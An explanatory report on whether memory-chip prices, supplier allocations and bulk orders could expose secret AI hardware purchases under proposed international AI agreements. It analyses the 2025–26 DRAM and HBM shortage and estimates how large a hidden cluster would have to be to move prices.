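# Memory Prices and Supplier Allocations as Evidence of Hidden AI Buildout

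## What do memory prices, allocations and orders record?

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of computers. DRAM chips hold the data and programs a processor is using, and lose them when the power goes off. Three companies, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make most of the world's DRAM. AI data centres buy so much of it that their growth drove a worldwide shortage and a steep rise in prices in 2025 and 2026. A large enough AI buildout therefore noticeably affects the memory market. If governments agreed to limit AI development, a state or company might buy AI hardware in secret, but its memory would have to come from much the same few factories. The question is whether market data (prices, suppliers' decisions about whom to serve, and bulk orders) could expose such a purchase.

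No published study has tested whether memory prices can reveal secret AI projects. The evidence is indirect and comes from market data, supply estimates, smuggling cases and proposals for verifying AI agreements.

### Hidden buildout

Hidden buildout means AI hardware that someone acquires without making the declaration an agreement requires. Commercial secrecy, such as a company concealing the size of its next data centre from competitors, does not count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, separates the task of finding chips that a state already owned but did not list when it joined from the task of tracking new chips from the factory into monitored buildings. Current memory data are mainly evidence about new purchases.

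Inspectors can enforce a limit on AI only on the computers they know about. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban the largest training runs and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also sets the limit in memory, at 1,280 gigabytes (GB) attached to the AI chips. An undeclared cluster could carry out the banned training, and a government that suspected its rivals of owning one would have less reason to comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the public statements and private documents of data-centre suppliers among the possible sources of detection,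 since a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips.

No international agreement in force requires anyone to declare memory purchases. The AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examine are proposals, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. An inspector starting today would have only the data that companies in the memory trade already produce for their own purposes.

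### Memory in an AI server

An AI server contains two kinds of processor, each with its own memory. The AI chips, which do the heavy arithmetic, keep the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and each task's working data in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits beside the processor in the same package. Generating text requires reading the model's active parameters repeatedly, so the rate at which memory delivers data often limits the speed of the whole machine. HBM raises that rate by sending data over many parallel lines. The manufacturer stacks 4 to 16 layers of DRAM, runs vertical wires through the silicon, and connects the stack to the processor over 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the HBM4 generation, compared with 32 for a graphics-memory chip. The H100 carries 80 GB in five stacks and can read all of it in less than a thirtieth of a second.

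The server's central processors (CPUs) prepare the data and run the surrounding software. They use conventional DRAM, which means all DRAM other than HBM. DDR is the standard type for PCs and servers, and in servers it usually comes on a removable circuit board called an RDIMM. LPDDR uses less power and is found in phones and some AI servers. GDDR is used in graphics cards. The large cloud companies' spending on memory for AI at first went mainly to HBM, LPDDR and the largest RDIMMs, but by the end of 2025 it had spread to RDIMMs of many sizes, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). TrendForce is a Taiwanese market research firm that supplies much of what outsiders know about memory prices.

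Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). At the report's average price for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, the memory for one CPU would be worth about $23,000. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash (the memory that stores files) will make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

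HBM and server modules (RDIMMs) reach a data centre by different routes. HBM arrives inside the AI chip, so the memory maker usually deals with the chip's designer and may never learn where the chip ends up. Four designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) consumed an estimated 92% of the world's HBM in 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI, cited by The Wire China. Cloud companies and server makers buy RDIMMs separately, so an RDIMM order points more directly to whoever is building the data centre.

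All these types compete for the same silicon wafers, and suppliers can move much of their capacity from one to another. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, then the leading generation, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, the current DDR standard. By October, TrendForce predicted in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) that DDR5 would become the more profitable product in early 2026 and that suppliers might shift capacity towards it. In July 2026, RDIMM supply was tight because HBM and a compact LPDDR module called SOCAMM were taking a growing share of wafers, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). HBM also needs more wafer area per bit than DDR does. A big purchase of one type can therefore raise the price of another, so a jump in DDR5 prices could result from heavy buying of DDR5, HBM or phone memory.

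### How memory is sold

Three companies earn most DRAM revenue. TrendForce estimated that Samsung took 37.8% of it in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). China's CXMT is fourth. Its share rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and then slipped to 9%. CXMT earned 97% of its 2025 revenue in China and Hong Kong, The Wire China reports. In HBM, Counterpoint Research puts SK hynix at 50% of the market, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded), and lists no other suppliers.

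Most DRAM is sold at contract prices, which a supplier and a large buyer negotiate for a stated quantity over a coming month, quarter or longer. The spot price applies to memory for immediate delivery. Spot traders are mostly distributors, brokers and module makers such as Kingston, which buy chips and assemble their own memory boards. The *FAQ* of DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, gives an undated estimate that the spot market handles only 5–10% of manufacturers' output.

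The spot market is so small that its prices can move differently from contract prices. In July 2019 the spot price rose by 24% on average, while the contract price of a common 8 GB product fell from $28.50 to $25.50. Suppliers held large unsold stocks at the time, and TrendForce judged in *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) that the spot market was too small to absorb them. A surge in the spot price alone is therefore weak evidence of a large new buyer, who would also struggle to buy enough memory for a data centre on the spot market.

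When demand exceeds supply, suppliers raise prices and also decide how much each customer or product will get, which is called allocation. Prices and allocations don't always move together. In late 2026, price growth slowed sharply while manufacturers kept restricting shipments, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). Industry sources told Han they expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, so Han's figure may describe what certain customers would receive rather than what the factories would make. If so, prices alone would have suggested that the market was easing while some buyers were running short.

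Long-term agreements widen that gap. These supply contracts last several years and often include committed volumes or prepayment. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) finds that large buyers are adopting them and relying less on the spot market. Evertiq, citing TrendForce, reports that price ceilings in such agreements now cover nearly half of all purchases. Once a contract reaches its ceiling, further demand can only show up as higher prices for buyers without a ceiling or as longer waits. After signing their agreements, North American cloud companies placed extra orders for RDIMMs in the third quarter of 2026, and TrendForce named those orders as the main reason contract prices rose. Its analysts could identify the buyers by questioning people in the industry, but not from prices alone.

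### From the factory to the data centre

Tracing a single server memory module gives an idea of which documents identify the user. A 64 GB RDIMM starts as part of a wafer in, say, a Samsung plant in South Korea. The plant logs how many wafers it started and how many working chips came out. Workers and machines then cut, test and package the chips and solder them to a circuit board, and the finished module gets a part number and a serial number. Up to this point, the records identify the module but not its user.

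The sale adds the names of the parties to the record. The customer places an order, the supplier decides how much of it to fill, and the sale produces a contract, an invoice and a delivery address. The customer may be a cloud company, a firm that assembles servers on its behalf, or a distributor who will resell the module. If the module crosses a border, the exporter files a customs declaration with the type of goods, their value, the destination and the parties to the shipment. The assembler fits the module into a server and records it in the server's parts list. If the server is exported, the customs declaration lists a computer and no longer lists the memory separately. Finally, the data centre's owner enters the server in an inventory.

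Private firms near the end of the supply chain usually hold the documents that connect a memory module to a building, while most published statistics come from the beginning of the chain.

### Who publishes what

DRAMeXchange gathers contract prices by surveying PC makers about what they paid and memory makers about what they charged. It checks the answers with distributors and agents and against its own reading of the market. Because the terms between any two firms are confidential, its *Price Information Center* gives only a high, a low and an average. DRAMeXchange's spot quotes are based mainly on actual transactions, some of which it can observe through its own trading department.

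DRAMeXchange's price survey leaves out special deals between sellers and a limited group of strategic customers, and the service names PC makers as the buyers behind its main DRAM series. It does not say which customers it regards as strategic, but the large AI buyers with multi-year agreements are the obvious candidates. A secret project's private deal with a supplier would also be missing from the survey, and could affect the published price only by leaving less memory for everyone else.

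Forecasts built on these surveys also change a good deal, even when the market's biggest buyers are not hiding. In October 2025 TrendForce raised its forecast for the increase in conventional DRAM prices that quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%, and warned that it would probably raise it again.

Output figures come from a separate survey. DRAMeXchange's *Market Intelligence* explains that analysts ask manufacturers about wafer starts, chips per wafer, the share of chips that work, and inventories. On the demand side, they interview traders and equipment makers. DRAMeXchange sells the detailed results. Its *Membership* page offers output by company, factory and memory type, including CXMT's, and an estimate of how many RDIMMs the largest data-centre operators use as a group, but not purchases by named customer.

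Company accounts also give official and sometimes audited totals for revenue and profit, but seldom a full list of customers. CXMT published its first half-year results as a listed company in August 2026, reporting net earnings of 77.6 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026).

| Data | Publisher | How often | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
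| Spot prices of common chips | DRAMeXchange | Three times a day | Free, with a short head start for members |
| Contract prices of PC memory | DRAMeXchange | Monthly | Free after members receive them |
| Contract prices of server modules | DRAMeXchange | Monthly | For sale |
| Output by company, factory and type | DRAMeXchange | Quarterly | For sale |
| Market shares | TrendForce, Counterpoint Research | Quarterly | Summary free, detail for sale |
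| Revenue and profit | Listed memory makers | Quarterly or half-yearly | Free |
| Trade by product and country | Customs offices | Usually monthly | Totals free, traders' names usually confidential |
| Terms of a single contract | No one | – | Confidential |

DRAMeXchange does not list HBM among its regular price series, although TrendForce comments on HBM prices in its press releases. The free data are therefore most extensive for PC memory and least extensive for the types that matter most in an AI data centre.

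A memory price records total scarcity, rising when buyers together want more than the factories deliver. The same rise could come from a declared cloud company, a phone maker building up stock or a secret cluster. An order records what a buyer intends to purchase, but the buyer may later cancel it, or may have inflated it because they expected to receive only part. An allocation record names a customer, but that customer may be a distributor or a server assembler rather than the owner of the data centre.

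## How did AI demand cause the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026?

AI companies raised demand for memory in two steps. They first bought AI chips, which need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of conventional DRAM. From late 2025 they also bought large quantities of conventional memory for ordinary servers. Memory makers had cut their investment only a few years earlier and needed years to build new factories, so production grew little and the average price more than quadrupled in a year. The largest buyers announced their plans publicly throughout, so the shortage shows roughly how the market behaves when its main customers do not hide their plans.

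### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Households and companies bought many PCs and phones during the pandemic, then far fewer afterward. By late 2022, memory makers held large unsold stocks and prices were falling. Micron announced in November 2022 that it would start about 20% fewer wafers. SK hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Samsung announced production cuts in April 2023.

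Memory sales recovered quickly. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts world sales at $165 billion in 2024. That was nearly 79% more than in 2023, which implies 2023 sales of about $92 billion.

A factory can raise its wafer starts again within months, but the cuts in investment had a longer effect because a plant that makers did not start building in 2023 was unlikely to produce chips in 2025. Makers that had just lost money on surplus capacity also had reason to be careful about adding more.

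### HBM and the trade ratio

The trade ratio is the number of bits of conventional DRAM that a factory gives up to make one bit of HBM. Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3e needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same generation of manufacturing process. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4. HBM needs more wafers because its vertical wires and many data lines make each chip larger, and because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack.

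Nvidia's next generation of AI processors could carry 384 GB of HBM each by 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. If each gigabyte of HBM displaces three gigabytes of DDR5, each processor would reduce DDR5 output by 1,152 GB. A hundred thousand processors would reduce it by about 115 million GB, enough for 7.2 million PCs with 16 GB each.

The ratio also affects the industry's total output. Suppose memory makers moved a fifth of their wafers from DDR5 to HBM. They would lose 20% of their output in bits and get back a third of that, or just under 7%, as HBM. Total output would fall by about 13% even with every factory running at full capacity, so flat or falling shipments don't necessarily mean that factories are sitting idle.

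AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an article on export controls, attributes most of the price rise at the end of 2025 to this shift of production towards HBM. The explanation fits the early part of the shortage well, but it leaves out a second source of demand that had become very large by the time the article appeared.

### AI demand spreads to ordinary servers

In the fourth quarter of 2025, cloud companies were expanding their buildout from AI servers to general-purpose servers. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, which summarises TrendForce's figures, links this change to a shift from training models to running them for users (inference). The companies placed large additional orders for RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, and contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45–50% in the quarter.

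AI agents strengthened the trend in 2026. They carry out tasks in many steps, often by running programs or searching for information, and much of this work runs on server CPUs. General-purpose servers with RDIMMs are the main memory platform for it, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). In October 2025, TrendForce expected server shipments to rise by only about 4% in 2026, with most of the additional memory demand coming from more memory in each server.

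Revenue figures suggest that conventional memory had become the larger source of growth. According to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from DDR and LPDDR grew faster. If HBM had remained the main cause of the price rise, its share would probably have held steady or grown.

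A weakness in the evidence for this second step is that an RDIMM in a server that runs AI agents is the same product as one in a server that runs a shop's database. Analysts attribute the orders to AI because of what cloud companies and their suppliers tell them. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will consume between 50% and 70% of all memory chips made in 2026, but data centres also do much work unrelated to AI. The AI explanation is very plausible given who was buying and what they were building, but nobody could derive it from memory data alone. An inspector looking for a secret AI project would have the same difficulty.

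Spending figures also need to be read with care, because a growing part of AI data centre budgets pays for more expensive memory. According to CSIS, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were due to raise their annual spending on AI data centres from $217 billion in 2024 to roughly $650 billion in 2026. In August 2026 TrendForce forecast that the big cloud companies' capital spending would grow by another 50% in 2027, and that the share going to DRAM and flash would rise from 47% to 68%. On these figures, for every $100 the companies spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Memory spending would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from $53 to $48, or by about 9%.

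### Why DDR5 became more profitable than HBM3e

The new demand for server memory changed what suppliers wanted to make. A wafer yields about a third as many bits of HBM as of DDR5, so HBM3e had to sell for at least three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and somewhat more to cover the cost of stacking. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e sold for just over four times the price of DDR5, so a wafer of HBM3e brought in at least a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5.

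If the HBM3e price had then stayed the same, the 45–50% rise in conventional DRAM prices in the fourth quarter of 2025 would have lowered the ratio from 4 to about 2.7, below the break-even point. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, which would have lowered the ratio to about 1.4. This rough calculation agrees with TrendForce's earlier projection that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3e early in 2026. HBM3e prices were unlikely to keep up, since three suppliers were competing and buyers already had healthy stocks. TrendForce expected HBM3e prices to be lower in 2026 than in 2025.

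Some manufacturers began to move capacity from HBM back to DDR5, according to a report listing from GII Research, a seller of market studies. The shift had limits, since SK hynix had reportedly already sold its entire 2026 output and HBM was again taking a growing share of wafers by July 2026. Suppliers could also restore the balance by charging more for HBM. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that conventional DRAM prices will rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the average including HBM by 15–20%, so HBM prices must be rising faster. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

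The price of HBM in late 2026 therefore partly reflects what suppliers could have earned by making server modules instead, so it can rise even if no one orders more AI chips.

### Why supply could not catch up

A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start operating, according to CSIS. Micron is building two plants in Idaho that will open in 2027 at the earliest, and SK hynix's new plants are unlikely to relieve the shortage before late 2027. Intel's chief executive said in 2026 that he expected no relief until 2028. In the meantime, suppliers can upgrade their manufacturing processes to fit more bits on each wafer, or open cleanrooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) sooner than planned.

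Because output was nearly fixed, additional demand mostly raised prices. Buyers who needed memory urgently outbid those who could wait, and prices rose until enough buyers dropped out. In such a market, even a fairly small change in demand can visibly move prices. That would help an inspector looking for a secret purchase, but harmless changes in demand from phone, PC and cloud companies can move prices too.

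### Prices from late 2025 to December 2026

TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM contract prices trace the surge and the slowdown that followed.

| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Reported afterwards | Evertiq |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | Forecast in February 2026 | TrendForce |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate | Evertiq |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast | Evertiq |
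| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | Forecast | EconoTimes |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | Forecast | EconoTimes |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% in each | Forecast | EconoTimes |

Industry revenue rose by 29.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025, from $41.40 billion to $53.58 billion. Contract prices rose much faster, by 50–55% with HBM included, while the number of bits shipped changed little. Revenue lagged contract prices because the suppliers' average selling prices rose less, by about 40% at Samsung, around 25% at SK hynix and 17% at Micron. Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier than its Korean competitors, and SK hynix sells more HBM, whose contract prices are steadier. Product mix and negotiation dates can thus produce differences of more than 20 percentage points between suppliers, and an inspector would have been wrong to take such a gap as a sign of an unusual customer.

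Conventional DRAM prices rose most steeply in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce forecast a record increase of 90–95%, and revenue figures suggest that this was about right. Counterpoint Research put DRAM revenue for the quarter at $97 billion, 81% above TrendForce's total for the previous quarter. Although this comparison mixes two firms' estimates, it fits TrendForce's forecast that the average DRAM price, including HBM, would rise 80–85%. Conventional DRAM prices nearly tripled over the two quarters.

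Revenue roughly doubled again between the first and third quarters, to just under $200 billion. TrendForce estimated third-quarter growth of 24.5%, so most of the increase must have come in the second quarter, when revenue would have grown by about two-thirds.

Higher prices account for most of the revenue growth in Counterpoint Research's third-quarter figures. Revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, or 4.69 times as high, while shipments in bits rose by about 4%. If both figures cover the same 12 months, revenue per bit rose by about 351% (4.69 / 1.04 = 4.51). TechRadar reports the 4% as growth "in the quarter", which could mean growth since the second quarter. Even if shipments had grown by 20% over the year, revenue per bit would still have been 3.9 times as high as before.

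The resulting average price of DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the surge. In the previous boom, in 2018, server modules peaked at about $1 per gigabit. Prices for some products rose even more. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Fortune* figures cited by TechRadar. That is $3 per gigabit, well above the average for all DRAM, even though the average includes expensive HBM. Large buyers with long-term agreements probably pay less than the widely quoted prices.

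Prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly. DRAMeXchange's benchmark for PC memory, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, reached a record $27.50 in October, 5.8% above September. The price of general-purpose PC DRAM set another record in November, its eighth monthly rise in a row, though weak PC demand held back the increase, according to *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Edaily. A day later, Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), citing Japan's *Nikkei*, reported that DRAM prices had more than doubled since the end of 2025 and that some buyers, including Chinese companies, were postponing purchases.

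*D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) reported that spot market suppliers were already cutting prices in mid-November to clear their stocks, while buyers waited for further falls. DDR4 was the weakest product. For a few weeks, spot prices suggested a weakening market while contract prices set records.

TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 imply that prices will be 8% to 31% higher at the end of that year than at the end of 2026. It expects DRAM revenue to grow by much more, 69%, to $1.15 trillion, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026). Revenue can grow faster than year-end prices because prices rose throughout 2026, so the average price in 2027 will be far above the 2026 average even if prices barely move. TrendForce's central forecast is that DRAM contract prices will first fall broadly in early 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before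 RAM does* (2026). The fall could come in late 2027 if server makers buy much less and companies start using up their stocks. Counterpoint Research expects prices to stabilise earlier, around the middle of 2027.

### Slower price rises and tighter supply

In October 2026 Han reported both slower price growth and worsening shortages. These seem contradictory at first, since a worse shortage should push prices up faster.

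Part of the answer is that the smaller percentage increase applied to a much higher price, so buyers faced a larger increase in dollars. A rise of 10–15% on a $48 chip adds between $4.80 and $7.20. A year earlier, when the same chip was $8.70, a rise of 45–50% would have added about $4.

Weaker demand from PC and phone makers slowed the average price increase. These companies were reaching the limit of what they could pay, and shipments of both products had fallen by about 20%. But suppliers kept moving capacity towards servers, so less memory was available to the PC and phone makers that still wanted it. Evertiq reports that PC makers were buying aggressively in late 2026 because they feared even tighter supply in 2027. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) had reported in September that the imbalance would worsen in 2027 as suppliers kept signing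 long-term agreements. The pricing terms of those agreements also limited price increases for some of the biggest customers.

Memory can shift from one large buyer to another with almost no change in price. Early in the fourth quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM not covered by long-term agreements, and North American companies quickly took that memory. 권 reports that Chinese companies also cut orders for data-centre flash drives, partly because they could not get enough AI chips. North American orders did not make up for this cut, and TrendForce forecast that flash prices would fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027.

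The flash forecast reflected the loss of Chinese demand. Demand for DRAM stayed about the same because North American companies replaced the Chinese buyers. If a secret buyer had taken over the cancelled orders instead, the effect on the DRAM price would have been much the same.

### How much did other causes contribute?

TrendForce, Counterpoint Research, CSIS and AI Frontiers all name AI as the main cause of the shortage. They differ mostly on how AI demand affected the memory market, with AI Frontiers and CSIS stressing HBM and Counterpoint Research stressing conventional memory. In June 2026, a coalition of American trade associations from industries hurt by the shortage, including carmaking, retail and medical devices, also blamed AI data centres when it asked the government for help. Several other causes made the shortage worse or changed who it affected.

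The most serious rival explanation is that suppliers deliberately limited production. When prices more than quadruple and shipments hardly grow, either factories are running at capacity or their owners are holding back output, and revenue and shipment data look the same in both cases. Suppliers' past conduct and their gains from the shortage both invite suspicion. Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices, and Samsung reported an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, roughly $80 billion, for the third quarter of 2026.

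There is some direct evidence that suppliers restrained production. In July 2026 TrendForce named "disciplined production cuts" by the leading manufacturers as one reason for rising contract prices in consumer DRAM, the kind used in televisions and set-top boxes. This was not an allegation that the manufacturers had an agreement, and the cuts concern a small, older part of the market that suppliers were leaving for more profitable products. In November 2025 TrendForce said suppliers' stocks were at a recent low, which was leading to hoarding. Low stocks count against the idea that suppliers caused the shortage by withholding large quantities of finished memory, though suppliers may still have held on to the little they had while prices rose. Figures for wafer starts at each factory would help show whether suppliers deliberately held back production, since that should leave usable capacity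 idle.

Stockpiling probably did little to start the surge. The same November 2025 bulletin reported falling stocks at PC makers, module makers, server manufacturers and cloud companies in the United States and China. Stockpiling would have raised those stocks, so most buyers were evidently using memory faster than they could replace it. Stockpiling became more important later. TrendForce expected server companies to build up stocks in the second half of 2026, and PC makers were buying ahead for 2027. These purchases increased demand but did not add computing power in the short run.

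Trade restrictions affected who received memory more clearly than they affected the total supply. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, more than a year before the steepest price rise. It also put CXMT, the fourth-largest DRAM maker, on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military, which makes Western firms reluctant to buy from it. CSIS reports that Apple asked for permission to use Chinese memory in some products, while Samsung, SK hynix and Micron opposed opening the market. But when foreign firms avoid CXMT's chips, Chinese customers use them and need fewer chips from elsewhere. Controls on manufacturing equipment could have a larger effect by slowing CXMT's expansion, although AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT had probably stockpiled enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

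The leading memory makers were phasing out DDR4, an older standard, to free capacity for newer memory. This had a large effect on a few products, since many devices cannot switch to DDR5 without a redesign. Consumer DRAM prices rose by more than 20% in November 2025, according to TrendForce's *Specialty DRAM Price Nov. 2025* (2025). Taiwanese makers moved capacity to the most profitable older products, which made DDR3, an even older type, scarce as well. Nanya, the largest of these makers, increased its revenue by 54.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, almost twice the industry's rate. In July 2026, the Taiwanese makers' additional DDR4 output still did not make up for what the big suppliers had withdrawn.

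By September 2026 DDR4 had become more expensive per gigabit than DDR5, which is newer and faster. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost about $26, or $3.25 per gigabit, compared with $3 for DDR5. Competition from AI for factory capacity had sped up this change, but new AI servers use DDR5 and LPDDR5X, so a rise in the DDR4 price would be poor evidence that someone was building AI servers.

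## Would a hidden AI cluster be large enough to move memory prices?

A secret project would probably have to buy around half a million H100s within one quarter to raise the average DRAM price by 5%. If it spread the purchase over two years, it would need several million. These figures depend heavily on how strongly other buyers react to higher prices, which economists have measured only roughly, so the plausible range for a single-quarter purchase is about 200,000 to 3 million chips. TrendForce's price forecasts have been wrong by far more than 5% in quarters when the main buyers were acting openly.

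### The memory in a cluster

A standard server with eight H100s holds 640 GB of HBM and about 2 terabytes of DDR5. Each H100 therefore comes with about 250 GB of DDR5, three times as much as its HBM. A cluster of 100,000 H100s contains 8 petabytes (8 million GB) of HBM and about 25 petabytes of DDR5.

Adding the two amounts would understate the cluster's effect on supply. At a trade ratio of 3, the 8 PB of HBM displace 24 PB of conventional DRAM, and the whole cluster uses capacity that could have produced 49 PB. That is 490 GB per H100, about half from each type of memory. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), which relays estimates from Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, uses a ratio of 4. That would raise the total to 57 PB, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how prices react.

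The same article puts world DRAM capacity at 40 exabytes (EB) for 2026, or about 10 EB a quarter. An exabyte is a thousand petabytes. Revenue data suggest a somewhat higher figure. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) puts DRAM revenue at $154.73 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce's estimate of 24.5% growth implies about $193 billion in the third. At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, that would buy nearly 13 EB. The calculations below use 10 EB, so they may overstate the effect of a hidden cluster by about a quarter.

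| Cluster | HBM | DDR5 | Conventional equivalent | Share of one quarter's output | Share of two years' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 0.8 PB | 2.5 PB | 4.9 PB | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| 100,000 H100s | 8 PB | 25 PB | 49 PB | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 1 million H100s | 80 PB | 250 PB | 490 PB | 4.9% | 0.6% |

The two-year shares assume that output stays at its 2026 level. If capacity grows by 10–15% a year, as the *Commercial Times* estimates, the shares would be slightly smaller.

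These are small amounts even compared with AI's own use of memory. The newspaper estimates that AI will take up nearly 20% of DRAM capacity in 2026, equivalent to almost 8 EB of conventional memory. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would add about 0.6% to that. The estimate is much less precise than that. For the main inference services of Google, Amazon and OpenAI, the newspaper started with 750 PB and doubled it to allow for redundancy and safety margins. This added 750 PB, more than 90 times the HBM in 100,000 H100s.

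Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. That corresponds to about 8 terabytes of conventional-equivalent memory, less than 0.0001% of a quarter's output, so memory prices could not help enforce the limit.

### Newer chips and other types of memory

A project starting in late 2026 would probably buy newer hardware than the H100. One of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 72 AI chips with 288 gigabytes of HBM4 each and 36 CPUs with 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR each, for a total of 20.7 terabytes of HBM and 54 terabytes of LPDDR. At a trade ratio of 3, a rack needs the equivalent of 116 terabytes of conventional DRAM, or 137 terabytes if the ratio for HBM4 is 4.

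If one of these chips does the work of four H100s, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 25,000 of them, or about 350 racks. Its memory would total 40 to 48 PB, almost the same as for the H100 cluster. Four is a cautious assumption, since the newer chip has a larger advantage in low-precision calculations. At eight H100s per chip, the memory would halve. Some other chips have more memory for the same computing power. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 76% more memory, according to Epoch AI, so 100,000 of them would require about 67 PB.

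A builder could also avoid HBM. GDDR7, the current graphics memory, takes 1.7 times as much capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to the *Commercial Times* estimates. If 100,000 AI chips each had 80 GB of GDDR7 instead of HBM, with the same DDR5 in the servers, the cluster would take as much capacity as about 39 PB of standard DRAM, compared with 57 PB for HBM at the newspaper's ratio of 4. With LPDDR, the total would be 33 PB, assuming LPDDR takes no more capacity per gigabyte than DDR5.

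The saving is smaller in practice because GDDR and LPDDR deliver data more slowly than HBM, so each chip spends more time waiting for data and the builder needs more chips. If the GDDR7 design needed 50% more chips, each with its own share of server memory, it would use about as much factory capacity as the HBM design. In most of these cases, the choice of memory changes the size of the purchase by less than a factor of two, which matters much less than whether the builder buys in one quarter or over two years.

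### From a share of supply to a change in price

An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that buyers purchase or producers make when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity of demand is −1.5, a 1% price rise leads buyers to purchase 1.5% less. If the elasticity of supply is 0.5, it leads producers to make 0.5% more.

Suppose a secret buyer orders 0.5% of a quarter's supply. At the old price, orders would exceed output by 0.5%. The price then rises until other buyers have cut their purchases and producers have raised output by enough to close the gap. Each 1% rise closes a part of the gap equal to the two elasticities added together, ignoring the minus sign on demand. This gives a simple formula for small changes:

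Price change (%) ≈ purchase as a share of supply (%) ÷ (size of demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If buyers cut their purchases by 1.5% for each 1% rise in price (a demand elasticity of −1.5) and suppliers don't respond, the 0.5% purchase would raise the price by about 0.33%. A secret purchase moves the price more when others respond less, so if buyers cut their purchases by only 0.2% for each 1% rise, the price would go up by 2.5%.

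Short-run supply elasticity was close to zero in 2026. Factories were full, and Evertiq reports that suppliers' inventories were at historic lows in the second quarter, so producers could not meet extra demand from stock. In Flamm's model in *An Analytic Assessment of "Dumping" in DRAMS*, the cost of making one more chip is constant until a factory reaches full capacity, and then becomes effectively infinite. The size of the price effect therefore depends almost entirely on demand.

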